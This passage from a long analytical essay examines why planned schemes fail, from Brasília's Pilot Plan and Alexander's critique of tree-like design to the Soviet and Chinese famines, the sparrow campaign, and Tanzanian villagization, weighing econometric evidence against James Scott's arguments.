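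The population forecast was also wrong. Niemeyer gave no date for his ceiling of 500,000. Heuzé writes that Costa's plan was to reach that number in 1980, other accounts say 2000, and Holston's figure is 557,000. In 1980 the core, which Brazilians call the Plano Piloto, or Pilot Plan, had 275,087 inhabitants, 23.4 percent of the Federal District's population. The satellite town of Ceilândia alone had 280,362. The 2022 census counted about 2.8 million people in the whole district. From a household survey a year earlier, the local government estimated that about 225,000 people lived in the Pilot Plan, roughly 8 percent of the census total. Officials have redrawn the core's boundaries since 1980, so the two shares are not strictly comparable.

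Heuzé says the satellite towns grew because most people could not get housing in the core. Public bodies received whole superblocks to build apartments for their own staff, which left out builders and street vendors, who did not work for these bodies. A fuller plan might have reserved land for these people near the centre, but it could not have guaranteed that they could afford it or that officials would let them stay.

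Brasília's federal district had the highest household income per person in the country in 2024, at 3,444 reais a month compared with 2,069 nationally, according to the national statistics office. It also ranked first in the United Nations Development Programme's human development index in 2021, at 0.814. But a national capital has many well-paid civil servants whatever its street plan, and district-wide averages don't show how the core compares with Ceilândia. Heuzé found in the 1980s that incomes were less low than in the rest of Brazil despite the influx of migrants, but that the arrangement of core, empty buffer and distant towns reinforced segregation.

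### A city without street corners

Holston also studied life inside the core. Newcomers complained that the city had no street corners, meaning it had no crowds and nowhere to run into people. Some used the word *brasilite*, roughly "Brasília-itis", for the effect of living there. Holston compared Brasília with older Brazilian towns, where continuous rows of buildings enclose the street like an outdoor room. In Brasília the buildings stand apart in open space and the roads mainly carry cars. The city lacked corners because Costa had planned the main roads so that traffic would never have to cross.

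Costa did plan for social life. He placed an entertainment centre where the two axes meet, with cafés, small courtyards and lanes like those of Venice, and described it as a mixture of Piccadilly Circus, Times Square and the Champs-Élysées. He also wanted long ground-floor buildings to join the nearby shops and offices. Maria Elisa Costa blames the emptiness of the centre on later designers, who kept the towers apart but did not fill in the ground between them. If she is right, the plan description contained this knowledge and it was lost afterwards. Frederico Flósculo Pinheiro Barreto, a professor of architecture at the University of Brasília, judged in 2007 that the northern half of the entertainment centre was faithful to Costa's sketch but the southern half was disjointed and unsafe.

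The neighbourhood shops are a clearer test, because here the builders did follow the text. Costa specified that the shop windows should face the trees and footpaths of the superblocks, with parking and motor access on the other side. His plan was explicit about how people would use the shops, but it was wrong. Holston found that shopkeepers and their customers soon treated the road side as the front, and the access road turned into something like an ordinary shopping street.

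The superblocks have been more successful. Flósculo counted them among Costa's best inventions and praised the sheltered space under the buildings, the green belts and the nearby schools. But he considered walking between the superblocks and the central sectors more dangerous than walking in any other Brazilian city. Freitas, a journalist, had the impression that residents love Brasília and outsiders hate it, but this wasn't based on a survey, and the residents of the core are a small and unusually well-off part of the population. UNESCO made the core a World Heritage Site in 1987.

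That year Costa described an evening visit to the bus station, which he had designed as part of a refined, cosmopolitan centre. People from the satellite towns lingered there to drink before going home. "They are right, I was the one who was wrong," he said. He was proud that they had taken over a place he had not designed for them.

### Mixed uses and short blocks

A year after Brasília opened, the American writer Jane Jacobs published the best-known explanation of what keeps a street lively. In *The Death and Life of Great American Cities* (1961), she argued that a lively district needs four things together: more than one main use, short blocks, buildings of different ages, and enough people.

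Mixed uses bring people to a street at different times of day. In an office district, the pavements are full in the morning, at lunch and at the end of the day. A restaurant there has to make its money in a couple of hours, so few restaurants open, and the streets are quiet in the evening. If people also live nearby or come to a theatre, the restaurant has customers at other times. The people on the pavement and the shopkeepers watching them also make the street safer, which attracts more people. Costa put the banks, the ministries and most of the housing in separate sectors, so each sector tends to be busy at some hours and empty at others.

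Short blocks matter because they give people a choice of route. On a square grid, someone who needs to go two blocks east and two blocks north has 6 shortest routes. If the planner halves the length of every block, the same trip covers four blocks east and four north, and there are 70. Jacobs observed that on Manhattan's long blocks, about 800 feet from corner to corner, neighbours in parallel streets seldom had a reason to walk down each other's. With more cross streets, their paths would meet more often and shops would have more places to catch passing trade. A superblock is about 250 metres on each side, almost exactly the length she complained of. But pedestrians can walk straight through it, under the raised buildings, so it mainly lacks shopfronts and passers-by.

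Jacobs relied on observation and anecdote. In *The Death and Life of Great Italian Cities* (2016), Marco De Nadai and colleagues tested her four conditions in Bologna, Florence, Milan, Palermo, Rome and Turin. They measured each district's vitality by its density of mobile-phone internet activity. They then used regression to see which features of land use, streets, buildings and population went with more activity, with data from the census, OpenStreetMap and other sources. All four conditions were associated with more activity. Busy districts tended to have many office workers, small streets, historic buildings, and cafés and similar meeting places within walking distance.

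These results support Jacobs, but not conclusively. The study counts an office worker checking a phone at a desk as urban activity even if the pavement outside is empty, which may partly explain why office workers mattered so much. Because it compared existing districts in a single period, it cannot show that cutting a new street through a long block would make the block busier. Shops and people may have gathered in old centres for other reasons. All six cities are old, and nothing in the sample resembles a Brasília superblock.

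### Why a simple plan looks like a tree

The architect and mathematician Christopher Alexander thought that planned cities had a more basic fault. In "A City is Not a Tree" (1965), he examined nine of them, including Brasília, and argued that their designers had organized them all as trees, or hierarchies. A collection of groups forms a tree if, for any two groups in it, either one lies entirely inside the other or they have nothing in common.

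Costa's system of addresses shows the structure. In his example, "N-Q3-L, apartment 201", N stands for the northern half of the city, Q3 a superblock and L a building. Each apartment is in one building, each building in one superblock and each superblock in one half. This is harmless in an address, but Costa arranged services in a similar way. He grouped the superblocks in fours, and each group was to share a church, secondary schools and a youth club. The educator Anísio Teixeira's school plan had kindergartens and ordinary schools in each superblock, plus a larger "park school" for every four superblocks.

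Friendships and errands cross the boundaries of such groups. A family might use the school in one group, a church in another and a doctor near work. Alexander called the alternative a semilattice, in which groups can overlap. If two groups in a semilattice overlap, whatever they share must also be one of its groups.

A tree allows far fewer groups than a structure in which groups can overlap. In a city with 20 elements, a tree can contain at most 19 groups of two or more elements. Reaching that maximum requires joining two pieces at a time, whether single elements or existing groups, until everything belongs to a single whole. Each join creates one group and reduces the number of separate pieces by one, so there can be only 19 joins. If groups can overlap freely, each element can be either in or out of a group, which gives 2^20, or 1,048,576, possibilities. Removing the empty group and the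 20 groups with only one element leaves 1,048,555.

Most of those million groups would be meaningless, and Alexander warned that overlap alone can produce chaos. The number shows how much a tree rules out, not how many connections a good city needs. It also describes designs, which people do not always follow. The residents who turned the shops around created a connection that Costa's arrangement had excluded.

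Alexander suspected that designers keep producing trees because the mind can easily picture a tree but cannot hold a complex overlapping structure in a single mental act. The jury's comments on Costa's plan fit this well. They listed as an advantage that one centre led to another, which made the plan easy to understand. Anyone who has to compare 26 plans in five days has good reason to value that. But the plan was easy to understand partly because it kept the functions separate, and Holston's informants disliked that separation.

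### What a zoning diagram cannot show

Alexander's own example was a street corner in Berkeley, California, where a drugstore had a newspaper rack at its entrance and a traffic light outside. People waiting for the light to change had nothing to do, so they looked at the papers, and some bought one. The light helped to sell newspapers, a simple interaction effect.

On a zoning diagram, the drugstore and its rack would be in a commercial area, while the light and the pavement would belong to the road. Each spot has one colour. The sale of the newspaper needs things from both areas and happens only when the light is red, and the diagram has no way to show either fact. A simple table can show the first:

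| Use of the corner | Pavement | Traffic light | Newspaper rack | Drugstore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road | ✓ | ✓ | | |
| Buying a paper while waiting | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Shopping at the drugstore | ✓ | | ✓ | ✓ |

The second and third rows share the pavement and the rack, but neither row contains the other, so no tree could include both. A planner could add the hours of each use, or draw the area each school and shop serves and let the areas overlap. Neither requires advanced mathematics. The entrants of 1957 could submit extra drawings at any scale, and Costa described cafés and theatres side by side in ordinary prose.

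It is harder to know what to put in the rows. Alexander could describe the Berkeley corner because he had seen people use it. No such corner existed on the site of Brasília in 1957, and an entrant who invented one might have been as wrong as Costa was about the shop windows. Planners could have studied corners in Rio, but they would still have had to guess which habits would survive the move.

The need to house the builders was foreseeable. Novacap was about to hire the workers itself, an engineer had already predicted the shantytowns, and by 1959 census takers were counting the people on the building sites and in the settlements around them. The competition organisers could have required every entrant to show where the workforce would live during and after construction.

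## What did the plans for collectivized agriculture leave out, and what did that cost?

When the Soviet Union and China reorganized farming, people suffered far more than in Brasília. About seven million people died in the Soviet famine of 1932–33, according to *The Causes of Ukrainian Famine Mortality, 1932-33* (Markevich, Naumenko and Qian, 2024). For China's famine of 1959–61, *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates from 16.5 to 45 million deaths. Both governments had grand designs for modern farms, but much of the damage came from the quotas that fixed how much grain each area had to hand over.

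### A wheat farm planned in a hotel room

In the 1920s many American and Soviet agricultural experts believed that farms should run like factories. Their showpiece was Thomas Campbell's 95,000-acre wheat farm in Montana, which Soviet visitors admired so much that they offered him a million acres. Campbell thought that farming was about 90 percent engineering and 10 percent agriculture. He picked flat, virgin land and grew wheat and flax because they needed little attention between sowing and harvest. Even so, a drought in the second year and the end of a government price support in the third cost the financier J. P. Morgan $1 million. The company struggled on until 1966, but Scott finds no evidence that it was more efficient than a family farm.

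Campbell turned them down. Three other Americans, M. L. Wilson, Harold Ware and Guy Riggin, agreed to plan a Soviet wheat farm of some 500,000 acres. In December 1928 they spent two weeks in a Chicago hotel room working out its layout, workforce, machinery, crop rotations and work schedule. The farm, named Verblud, opened near Rostov-on-Don with 375,000 acres intended for wheat. It produced a lot of grain in its early years but failed economically. Scott blames the ways the site differed from the imaginary one in the plan, such as its soils, weather, roads, politics and the habits of its workers, but he does not say how much each mattered. Ware had already spent much time in the Soviet Union, so the planners had some knowledge of the country.

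Soviet planners often worked in the same way. In March 1930 an official visiting the Urals complained that twelve agronomists had spent twenty days planning a commune that did not yet exist, without once going out to the fields. At Velikie Luki, in the west, planners divided an 80,000-hectare scheme into 32 equal squares on a map, ignoring the villages, rivers, hills and swamps. Residents' knowledge of where the swamps were was unwritten, but the planners could have learned it by visiting. Most collective farms eventually took over roughly the land of the old village, which suggests that officials could correct this kind of mistake.

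### From collective farms to famine

The Soviet government wanted grain to feed its growing cities and to pay for imported machinery. From 1928 it demanded that peasants sell it grain at about a fifth of the market price. When peasants refused, officials arrested them and seized their grain, land, equipment and animals. During this struggle, in late 1929, Stalin's government decided on full collectivization and sent 25,000 party members from the towns to carry it out. According to Scott, scholars who agree on little else accept that the main purpose of collectivization was to secure the grain.

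Peasants had to give up their land, livestock and tools and work on collective farms. By the summer of 1932, more than 60 percent of rural households belonged to one. *Stalin's Famine*, by the economist Naumenko, explains that collectives appealed to the state because one collective granary is easier to search than a hundred households. But because the government could take the whole surplus, peasants had little reason to grow one. The country lost more than half of its livestock to slaughter, including many of the animals that pulled its ploughs.

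The government had some evidence that output might suffer. Before 1929, collective and state farms used about 10 percent of the labour force but produced only 2.2 percent of farm output. Larger and better-equipped farms might still have succeeded, but these figures gave no reason to expect them to do so quickly.

Planners based delivery quotas on the state's needs and a usually unreliable estimate of the harvest, then divided the total among provinces, districts and farms. Every farm protested that its quota was impossible, because a farm that met its quota would get a higher one next time. Peasants also had a long history of hiding land from officials, and the 1917 census had missed about 15 percent of arable land. A truthful report of hunger therefore looked much like the usual plea for a smaller quota.

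The published harvest figures were exaggerated too. To correct them, Markevich and colleagues took the amount of grain the state collected, which officials had physically counted, and combined it with once-secret figures for the share of the harvest that this represented. Their results for Ukraine show what happened as the harvests shrank:

| Harvest | Grain produced (million tonnes) | Grain taken by the state (million tonnes) | Share taken |
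|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | 23.2 | 7.7 | 33% |
| 1931 | 16.8 | 7.3 | 43% |
| 1932 | 9.1 | 4.2 | 46% |

The state took much less grain in 1932 than in 1931, but the harvest fell even faster. News of starvation had reached Moscow after the poor harvest of 1931, and the government did not lower its demands. Hungry peasants ate grain they needed for seed, which reduced the next harvest further.

After the 1932 collections, rural Ukraine kept about 0.5 kilograms of grain per person per day. Markevich and colleagues put the need at 0.778 kilograms, based on generous Soviet guidelines for working people. If all of Ukraine's grain had stayed in Ukraine, each person, including those in cities, could have had 0.79 kilograms, which is barely enough even before storage and transport losses of perhaps 5 percent. But people can survive on less than a working ration, and the regions that starved in 1921–22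 had kept less than 0.628 kilograms. The other republics grew about one kilogram per person per day, so they could have avoided famine without Ukrainian grain. Naumenko adds that the whole country harvested almost twice as much in 1932 as in 1921, and about as much as in 1936, when no mass starvation followed.

### Weather, collectivization and bias against Ukrainians

Ukraine had about 20 percent of the Soviet population and at least 40 percent of the famine deaths. Bad weather, collectivization and hostility to Ukrainians could each help explain this, and researchers have tried to separate their effects.

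In *The Political Economy of Famine* (2021), the economist Naumenko found that among Ukrainian districts with similar growing conditions, past productivity and weather in 1932, those with more collective farming had higher mortality. She attributes up to 52 percent of the excess deaths to collectivization and no more than 8.1 percent to weather. Based on the weather alone, the harvests of 1931 and 1932 should have been close to the 1924–29 average. Naumenko concludes by elimination that collectivization caused the shortfall, which follows only if the weather data capture the natural causes of crop failure. The historian Mark Tauger gives those causes more weight. Markevich and colleagues also note that Naumenko could not separate famine deaths from normal ones because her data came from a single period.

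Markevich and colleagues, who include Naumenko, used annual data from nineteen provinces in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus. No systematic records of deaths by ethnic group survive, so they tested whether mortality rose more in provinces where the 1926 census had counted more Ukrainians. In simplified form, their equation is:

D = β(U × F) + γ(G × F) + other factors

D is the number of deaths per 1,000 people in the year after a harvest, U is the Ukrainian share of the rural population, and G is grain production per person. F equals 1 for the 1932 harvest and 0 for all others. The other factors include each province's usual death rate, changes that affected every province in the same year, and the share of people living in towns.

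The estimates of γ were positive, but so variable that Markevich and colleagues treat them as showing no relationship between grain and deaths. If poor harvests explained who died, γ would be negative, because places with more grain would have had fewer deaths. The estimate of β was about 51, which means that an entirely Ukrainian province would have had about 51 more famine deaths per 1,000 people than a province with no Ukrainians but the same weather and urban share. The average death rate in normal years was 21 per 1,000.

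The same pattern appeared in Russia and Belarus, and among districts of the same province, so it did not depend on Ukraine's borders. When two provinces had similar harvests, the state took more from the one with more Ukrainians. Markevich and colleagues estimate that this heavier procurement explains about half of the difference in mortality. Even the procurement targets published in 1928, before full collectivization, were biased the same way.

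They calculate that if Ukrainians had died at the same rate as other people, famine deaths would have been 92 percent lower in Ukraine and 77 percent lower across the three republics. They infer what happened to individuals from differences between places, so some unmeasured feature of Ukrainian areas could account for part of the gap in death rates. These percentages also cannot be added to the 52 percent that Naumenko attributes to collectivization. Officials collectivized the more Ukrainian districts more intensively, so many of the same deaths count towards both.

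### Soviet warnings and the dispute over intent

Soviet leaders received explicit warnings. In August 1932 Stalin told his deputy Lazar Kaganovich that party committees in about fifty Ukrainian districts had spoken out against the quotas. He took this as a political threat and wrote that the government "could lose Ukraine". The novelist Mikhail Sholokhov warned him that peasants along the Don were close to starvation. In May 1933 Stalin replied that the peasants were saboteurs waging a "quiet" war on the Soviet state.

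Soviet leaders may not have known exactly how small the 1932 harvest was. But they ignored the hunger, and a more detailed report would hardly have helped when Stalin treated hunger as evidence of sabotage. In December 1932 the party leadership accused Ukrainian nationalists of obstructing the grain collections and ordered local authorities to crush them. In January 1933 the leadership closed the borders of Ukraine and the North Caucasus to stop peasants from leaving. The aid Ukraine received in 1932 came to about 15 grams per person per day.

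Historians disagree about whether the Soviet leadership intended the famine, which Ukraine considers a genocide. Robert Conquest and Anne Applebaum describe it as deliberate Soviet terror against Ukraine. R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft argue that Ukraine suffered because it was a major grain region with bad weather, and that the government had no bias against Ukrainians as such. The statistical evidence now makes the claim of no bias hard to defend. Naumenko thinks policy created the famine, but that statistics cannot establish whether the bias came from Stalin, the Politburo or local officials. The evidence does not show that anyone planned a famine, and nobody has found an order from Stalin to starve Ukrainians, but the leaders already knew that people were starving when they closed the borders.

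### China's fixed quotas

In 1957 Mao Zedong warned party members not to commit "Stalin's mistake" of taking too much grain, which he believed had turned Soviet peasants against their government. Two years later his own government took far too much from many rural areas.

By then China had collectivized its farms and banned private stores of grain. Peasants ate in communal kitchens and could not move elsewhere when the food ran out. Meng and colleagues estimate that after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had an average of 2,329 calories per person per day. They estimate that people needed 1,871 calories for heavy work and healthy child development, and 804 to survive. The survival figure and the official harvest statistics are uncertain, but the average exceeded even the higher requirement, and the researchers reached a similar conclusion using their own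 estimates of production. So many people could have starved only if food was distributed very unevenly within the countryside.

Meng and colleagues found that mortality during the famine was higher in provinces that produced more food per person. To avoid relying on exaggerated reports, they estimated production from weather, land, population and growing conditions. They also used the 1990 census to compare the number of survivors born in each county, because famine reduces births and kills young children. By this measure too, places well suited to growing grain appeared to have suffered more.

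They attribute this to the quota system. The state set each area's quota before the harvest, often using production figures from two or more years earlier. It took a larger share from productive areas and could not easily adjust the quotas when the harvest was poor.

A simple example shows why this hurts the better farming region. Suppose that two regions have equal populations, and each person needs 200 units of grain. The state expects one region to produce 300 units a head and the other 220, and fixes its quotas to take everything above 200. Output then falls by 20 percent in both regions:

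| Units of grain per person | Richer region | Poorer region |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harvest | 300 | 220 |
| Fixed quota | 100 | 20 |
| Actual harvest | 240 | 176 |
| Left to eat | 140 | 156 |

The richer region starves worse although it still produces more, and although average output, at 208, exceeds what people need. If P is the expected harvest per person, N is the need and d is the fraction by which output falls, each person keeps:

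(1 − d)P − (P − N) = N − dP

The growers bear the entire loss, dP, because the state still takes the same amount of grain. For a given percentage fall in the harvest, they lose more grain where the expected harvest was larger.

If officials could reset the quotas after the harvest, they could take 40 units from each person in the richer region and give 24 to each person in the poorer one, leaving everyone with 200. But for every two people, one from each region, only 16 units would remain for the cities, exports and reserves, instead of the 120 the state had planned to collect. A flexible quota shifts the loss to these uses, and the state has to be willing to accept that. China had more room to accept that loss than this example allows. Meng and colleagues calculate that the 1959 harvest would have provided 2,421 calories a day for everyone in the country, including people in the cities.

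To estimate how much the quotas contributed, they projected each province's harvest from its output two years earlier and its previous growth. Mortality was higher where the actual harvest fell further below this projection. From this relationship, they attribute 32 to 43 percent of the famine's deaths to the inflexible quota system. The estimate depends on how closely the projections match the targets officials used. It leaves more than half of the deaths to other causes, such as the political zeal of provincial leaders.

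False reports made it harder to correct the quotas. Some local leaders reported too little grain, to keep the rest for their villages or themselves, while others reported too much, to win promotion or satisfy their superiors. A fixed quota gave them less reason to lie about the latest harvest, but it also meant that an honest report of crop failure had little effect. A political purge in 1957 had removed many of the statisticians who might have produced better figures.

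Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, was the only senior leader known to have raised the possibility of famine. He did so at a meeting in Lushan in July 1959, several months before that year's grain collections. The government went ahead with the collections despite his reports, partly because many leaders did not believe them. It began to respond systematically only in the summer of 1960, after a large share of the victims had died. In 1961 it ended the famine by sending large amounts of grain to the countryside.

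Villagers knew how much they had harvested, but this knowledge went unwritten because the figures that reached the central government were late or false. Mao and Peng had both pointed out the general danger of taking too much of the harvest, but it went unheeded. Probably no one knew at the time that the quotas, combined with a nationwide fall in output, made the better farming regions starve worse. Meng and colleagues were the first to document that pattern, more than fifty years later.

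The question of intent is different for China than for the Soviet Union. Markevich and colleagues note that deaths in China showed little ethnic pattern and were high in the rural areas that formed the leadership's political base. Meng and colleagues think that some leaders may have been genuinely overoptimistic about production. The Chinese government blamed bad weather and local officials who exaggerated their harvests. Recent researchers mostly argue about how much each of the government's policies contributed to the deaths.

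### The campaign against sparrows

In 1955, while China was preparing a long-term plan for agriculture, farmers told Mao that sparrows ate their grain. He added sparrows to a list of pests to eliminate, along with rats, flies and mosquitoes. The farmers were right about the grain, so this mistake began with the kind of practical local knowledge that Scott accuses planners of ignoring. The objections came from scientists, who pointed out that sparrows also eat insects that attack crops, and insects can make up 70 to 80 percent of a young sparrow's diet. The biologist Zhu Xi cited Frederick the Great of Prussia, who had tried to eliminate sparrows in 1744, suffered outbreaks of pests and had to import new birds.

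Mao went ahead, and in 1958 millions of people destroyed nests, smashed eggs and banged pots to keep sparrows flying until they dropped from exhaustion. *Campaigning for Extinction* (Frank, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that people killed about two billion sparrows in two years.

Frank and colleagues tried to measure the damage, although nobody had counted the sparrows or insects in each county. They used modern bird sightings and data on climate, soil and elevation to score how suitable each county was for sparrows. Counties with high scores had presumably lost more birds. They then compared how harvests changed in high- and low-scoring counties between 1954 and 1965. The harvest data came from county histories compiled in the 1990s, when officials had less reason to exaggerate.

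For each standard-deviation increase in the score, rice output in 1958–61 fell by an additional 5.3 percent and wheat output by 8.7 percent. Before the campaign, output in the high-scoring counties had not been falling relative to the others. Output of sweet potatoes, which grow underground and are less exposed to locusts, did not fall in the same way and later rose in those counties. This fits the idea that insects caused the damage, but the researchers could not check it directly because they had no records of pest outbreaks. They attribute 19.6 percent of the crop losses during the famine to the killing of sparrows.

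They also estimate that it caused 1.95 million deaths, about 6.5 percent of the famine's total. The state collected more grain from the counties that had been best for sparrows, probably because it expected their harvests to improve. In 1960, a one-standard-deviation increase in the score was associated with 3.3 more deaths per 1,000 people, or 9.6 percent of the average death rate that year.

The death estimate is much less certain than the crop estimate. Frank and colleagues could not distinguish the score's effect on mortality from zero when they combined the years 1958 to 1961, and the effect almost disappeared once they accounted for which crops each county was suited to grow. A cruder comparison gave a clearer result, with about five more deaths per 1,000 people in counties above the median score than in those below it. The campaign probably did make the famine worse, but the number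 of deaths it caused could be well above or below two million. Many of those deaths must also be among the ones that Meng and colleagues attribute to inflexible quotas, since Frank and colleagues doubt that losing the sparrows would have killed so many people if the state had taken less grain.

Nobody in 1958 could have calculated these losses, but people already knew that sparrows eat crop pests, and the campaign went ahead anyway. In November 1959 Zhang Jinfu, the party secretary of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, sent Mao a report with detailed data on what sparrows ate. Mao read it, and in March 1960 he ordered the killing to stop and replaced sparrows with bedbugs on the list of pests. That year, as famine deaths peaked, Vice Premier Tan Zhenlin was still praising the campaign and claiming that crop yields were growing steadily.

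## Was it the simplified plan or the force behind it?

According to Scott, simplification leads to disaster only when combined with a high-modernist ideology, a coercive state and a weak civil society. Collectivization, which killed millions of people in the Soviet Union and China, is a poor test of this claim because both governments simplified, coerced and took grain at the same time. There are at least three rival explanations. Driving people off their land may ruin them whatever the plan. A government may want the harvest, in which case farmers go hungry because the scheme takes their grain as intended. Or the incentives may be bad, so that officials gain by reporting progress and farmers gain nothing by growing more.

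Tanzania's resettlement of its rural population in the 1970s helps distinguish these explanations. The government used force, but much less than Stalin or Mao did, and one of its aims was to bring people schools, clinics and clean water.

### Tanzania's planned villages

In 1967 Tanzania had 12 million people, nearly 95 percent of them rural, and more than 120 ethnic groups (Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues, *State Building in a Diverse Society*, 2025). Most rural people lived in scattered homesteads. President Julius Nyerere thought the state could serve them only if they moved closer together, and he wanted them to farm communal fields with modern methods. He called the policy *ujamaa*, roughly "familyhood", and at first he relied on persuasion.

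Progress was slow. In 1970 Nyerere decided that everyone in Dodoma, a drought-prone region, should move to villages within fourteen months. Officials told people that only villagers would receive famine relief. Planning teams had one day to design each village. In December 1973 Nyerere made village living compulsory nationwide. Police and militia oversaw the moves, and they burned or pulled down many houses, partly to stop people from returning.

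Nyerere reported that about 2 million people lived in villages in 1973 and 9.1 million in June 1975, and he later gave a figure of 13 million, in 7,684 villages. *Land Reform, Property Rights and Private Investment* (Makamu and Kazianga, 2017) reports that the campaign moved about eleven million people. That matches the increase in Nyerere's count from 2 million to 13 million, but the increase must overstate how many people moved, because officials in some areas just registered existing settlements as planned villages. Most of the people who moved went no more than about eight kilometres.

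Officials liked to put villages beside main roads, where they could reach and supervise them easily. Scott reports that roughly 60 percent of the new villages stood on semi-arid land unsuitable for permanent cultivation, so farmers had to walk a long way to usable plots. Many sites were far from water and firewood. Some farmers whose crops depended on annual flooding lost those fields and received poor soil on higher ground. Farmers who lived far from their fields could no longer guard the crops against pests, and crowding people and livestock together helped spread cholera and animal diseases.

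The farmers knew these things about their land, but site plans drawn up in a day left them out. At least one specialist explicitly warned that concentrated settlement would cause overcrowding and soil erosion unless the government also supplied new technology, and the campaign went ahead without that technology.

Tanzania had to import huge amounts of food from 1973 to 1975. Nyerere said the 1.2 billion shillings spent on it would have bought a cow for every family. Scott blames the campaign, but the nationwide order came only in December 1973, so it cannot explain the 1973 imports. Tanzania also suffered droughts in the 1970s. Moving millions of farmers in a hurry very probably reduced the harvests, but the import figures do not show by how much.

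### Extraction, incentives and force

Extraction explains Tanzania less well than it explains the Soviet Union. The government did make farmers grow particular crops, sometimes at prices the farmers thought confiscatory. But it largely exempted rich farming areas such as Kilimanjaro from resettlement, partly because it needed the revenue from their cash crops, so officials evidently suspected that resettlement would reduce output. They may have cared more about control than about output. *Building a Peaceful Nation* (2015), a history of Nyerere's first years in power, describes village settlement as partly an effort to establish the new state's sovereignty in the countryside.

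Bad incentives account for much of what happened on the communal fields. The work rarely made a profit, and the village committee could keep any profit there was, so families focused on their own plots. Makamu and Kazianga cite figures showing that by 1979 about 90 percent of peasants had moved to new settlements, but communal plots produced only 5 percent of the country's farm output. Officials competed to report the largest numbers. One had planned to resettle people selectively, but abandoned the plan when he heard that a neighbouring region had almost finished. He admitted that the rush produced poorly planned villages.

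Scott thinks that more time and skill would not have saved the plan, because no state could have gathered and used everything each group of farmers knew about its surroundings. This is plausible for knowledge of how to combine crops or move herds with the seasons. It is much less plausible as an explanation of the worst mistakes, since a surveyor could have found out in a week whether a site had water.

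People had already formed communal villages without compulsion, so communal farming in Tanzania did not have to begin with soldiers and lorries. From 1960, young activists in the poor district of Songea set up communal villages, eventually fifteen, under the Ruvuma Development Association. Each village worked out its own arrangements, and neighbours envied the villages' school, mill and marketing cooperative. When the government ordered every family to grow an acre of tobacco, the association protested, and in 1968 the government banned the association. The villages had received so much outside money that nobody can say whether they would have supported themselves.

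Ethiopia later tried a similar plan with more force. Its military government claimed in March 1986 that it had settled 4.6 million peasants in 4,500 villages in about a year. Each village was supposed to have 1,000 inhabitants, and each family compound 1,000 square metres. Scott writes that the government's rural policy killed hundreds of thousands of people. Drought and armed rebellion also contributed to the suffering, so the difference in outcomes between the two countries can't be attributed to force alone.

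How far people were moved also mattered. A typical farmer in Tigray, in the northern highlands, grew about fifteen crops a season and knew when and how deep to plant each variety. Officials moved some highlanders to places as different as the Gambella lowlands, where this knowledge was nearly useless. A Tanzanian who had moved eight kilometres could still use most of what he knew, and might slip back to his old fields. Force and lost knowledge therefore partly overlap as explanations, because moving people so far from the land they understood took force.

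### The villages forty years later

The economist Osafo-Kwaako (2013), in *Essays in Economic History and Development*, compared Tanzanian districts that the campaign affected to different degrees, using district records from the 1970s and later censuses and household surveys. Districts with a higher share of planned villages soon had higher literacy, more years of schooling and more people who finished primary school. Today they have more of some public services and residents who take part in community activities more often. But consumption per person is significantly lower, and residents consider their officials less honest.

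The villagized districts might have been poorer even without villagization. To deal with this, Osafo-Kwaako used only the variation in villagization that he could predict from drought and ethnic diversity in the 1970s. The method works only if drought and diversity affect today's consumption solely through villagization. That is a strong assumption, because either could have made a district poorer in other ways. In *Three essays on agriculture and economic development in Tanzania* (2016), Silwal also found that households in heavily villagized districts did worse on various current measures.

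Makamu and Kazianga compared individual villages instead of districts, using surveys from 2008 to 2012. Landowners in villages the campaign created were about 10 percentage points more likely to be able to sell their land or borrow against it than landowners in nearby villages. Women's land rights were also somewhat stronger. Clan heads had previously allocated the land, but the campaign gave families their own plots with an official record. Farm yields were about the same in both groups of villages. Officials did not choose the sites at random, so other differences between the villages could explain some of these results.

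The most careful design is that of Carlitz and colleagues, whose team included Osafo-Kwaako. Besides moving people, the government had taken over the schools and introduced lessons in political education that stressed the nation over the tribe. Children who went to primary school in the 1970s received these lessons, and their older neighbours did not. In simplified form, the researchers estimated:

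Y = β(V × C) + district effects + cohort effects

Y is how strongly a person identifies with Tanzania rather than an ethnic group, V is the share of the district's rural population in registered villages in 1978, and C equals 1 for people of primary-school age during the campaign and 0 for the comparison group. The district effects remove lasting differences between places, and the cohort effects remove differences between generations that are common to all districts. β measures the extra gap between the generations where villagization went further.

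Among people who were at school during villagization, a one-standard-deviation increase in villagization strengthened national identity by 0.23 standard deviations, measured about two decades after the policy ended. Men in this group were also more likely to marry outside their ethnic group. They had more respect for state authority and more trust in state media, but were more willing to accept one-party rule and demanded less accountability from the government. In other generations, national identity was no higher in heavily villagized districts, so resettlement alone seems to have done little to strengthen it.

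Villagization varied fairly little in this sample. The average district had 95 percent of its rural people in registered villages, and the lowest had 52 percent. The estimates therefore compare nearly complete resettlement with less complete resettlement, and they cannot show what would have happened in a district with no resettlement.

Osafo-Kwaako's thesis had found the opposite about politics, with more rejection of one-party rule in villagized districts. But the thesis left out the generation that had received political education in the planned villages, which Carlitz and colleagues studied. Parents in a district could easily have resented the party that had burned their houses while their children learned at school to admire it.

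Some of those who moved remember the move favourably. *Engendering Villagization*, a study based on interviews in Lindi in 2010 and 2014, reports that women there described lasting benefits from resettlement. Lower consumption is still a serious harm, and the surveys don't record the deaths and suffering of the 1970s.

### Who was doing the simplifying?

In *Beyond "the State" and Failed Schemes*, the anthropologist Tania Li (2005) argued that Scott should have asked what such schemes do, with all their messy effects, instead of only why they fail. That question suits the mixed results described above. Li also objected to the picture of a single, all-seeing state that sits above society and extends its power outward. Reformers, scientists and non-governmental organizations also try to govern people.

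Scott's chapter on Tanzania already answers part of Li's criticism. He describes officials who bent the campaign to suit themselves, dropping measures that would have given power to villagers, such as elected councils, and keeping those that strengthened their own position. He also traces the plan to colonial schemes and notes that the World Bank and the American aid agency USAID shared its vision until very late. So he did not think a single planner in the capital had designed and carried out everything. But he still explains the failures mainly by what the state could not see. Li's criticism applies to that emphasis, because ignorance doesn't explain why an official would register a village on a site he knows is dry.

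In his review *Smelling Like a Market* (2001), the anthropologist Fernando Coronil complained instead that markets simplify too. Scott's introduction had already called global capitalism perhaps the most powerful force for homogenization. In an interview that Crooked Timber published in *Scott versus Hayek* (2010), Scott gave the example of Chicago's grain trade. Merchants sorted many kinds of grain into two or three grades for storage and shipping, and farmers in the region responded by growing a single crop.

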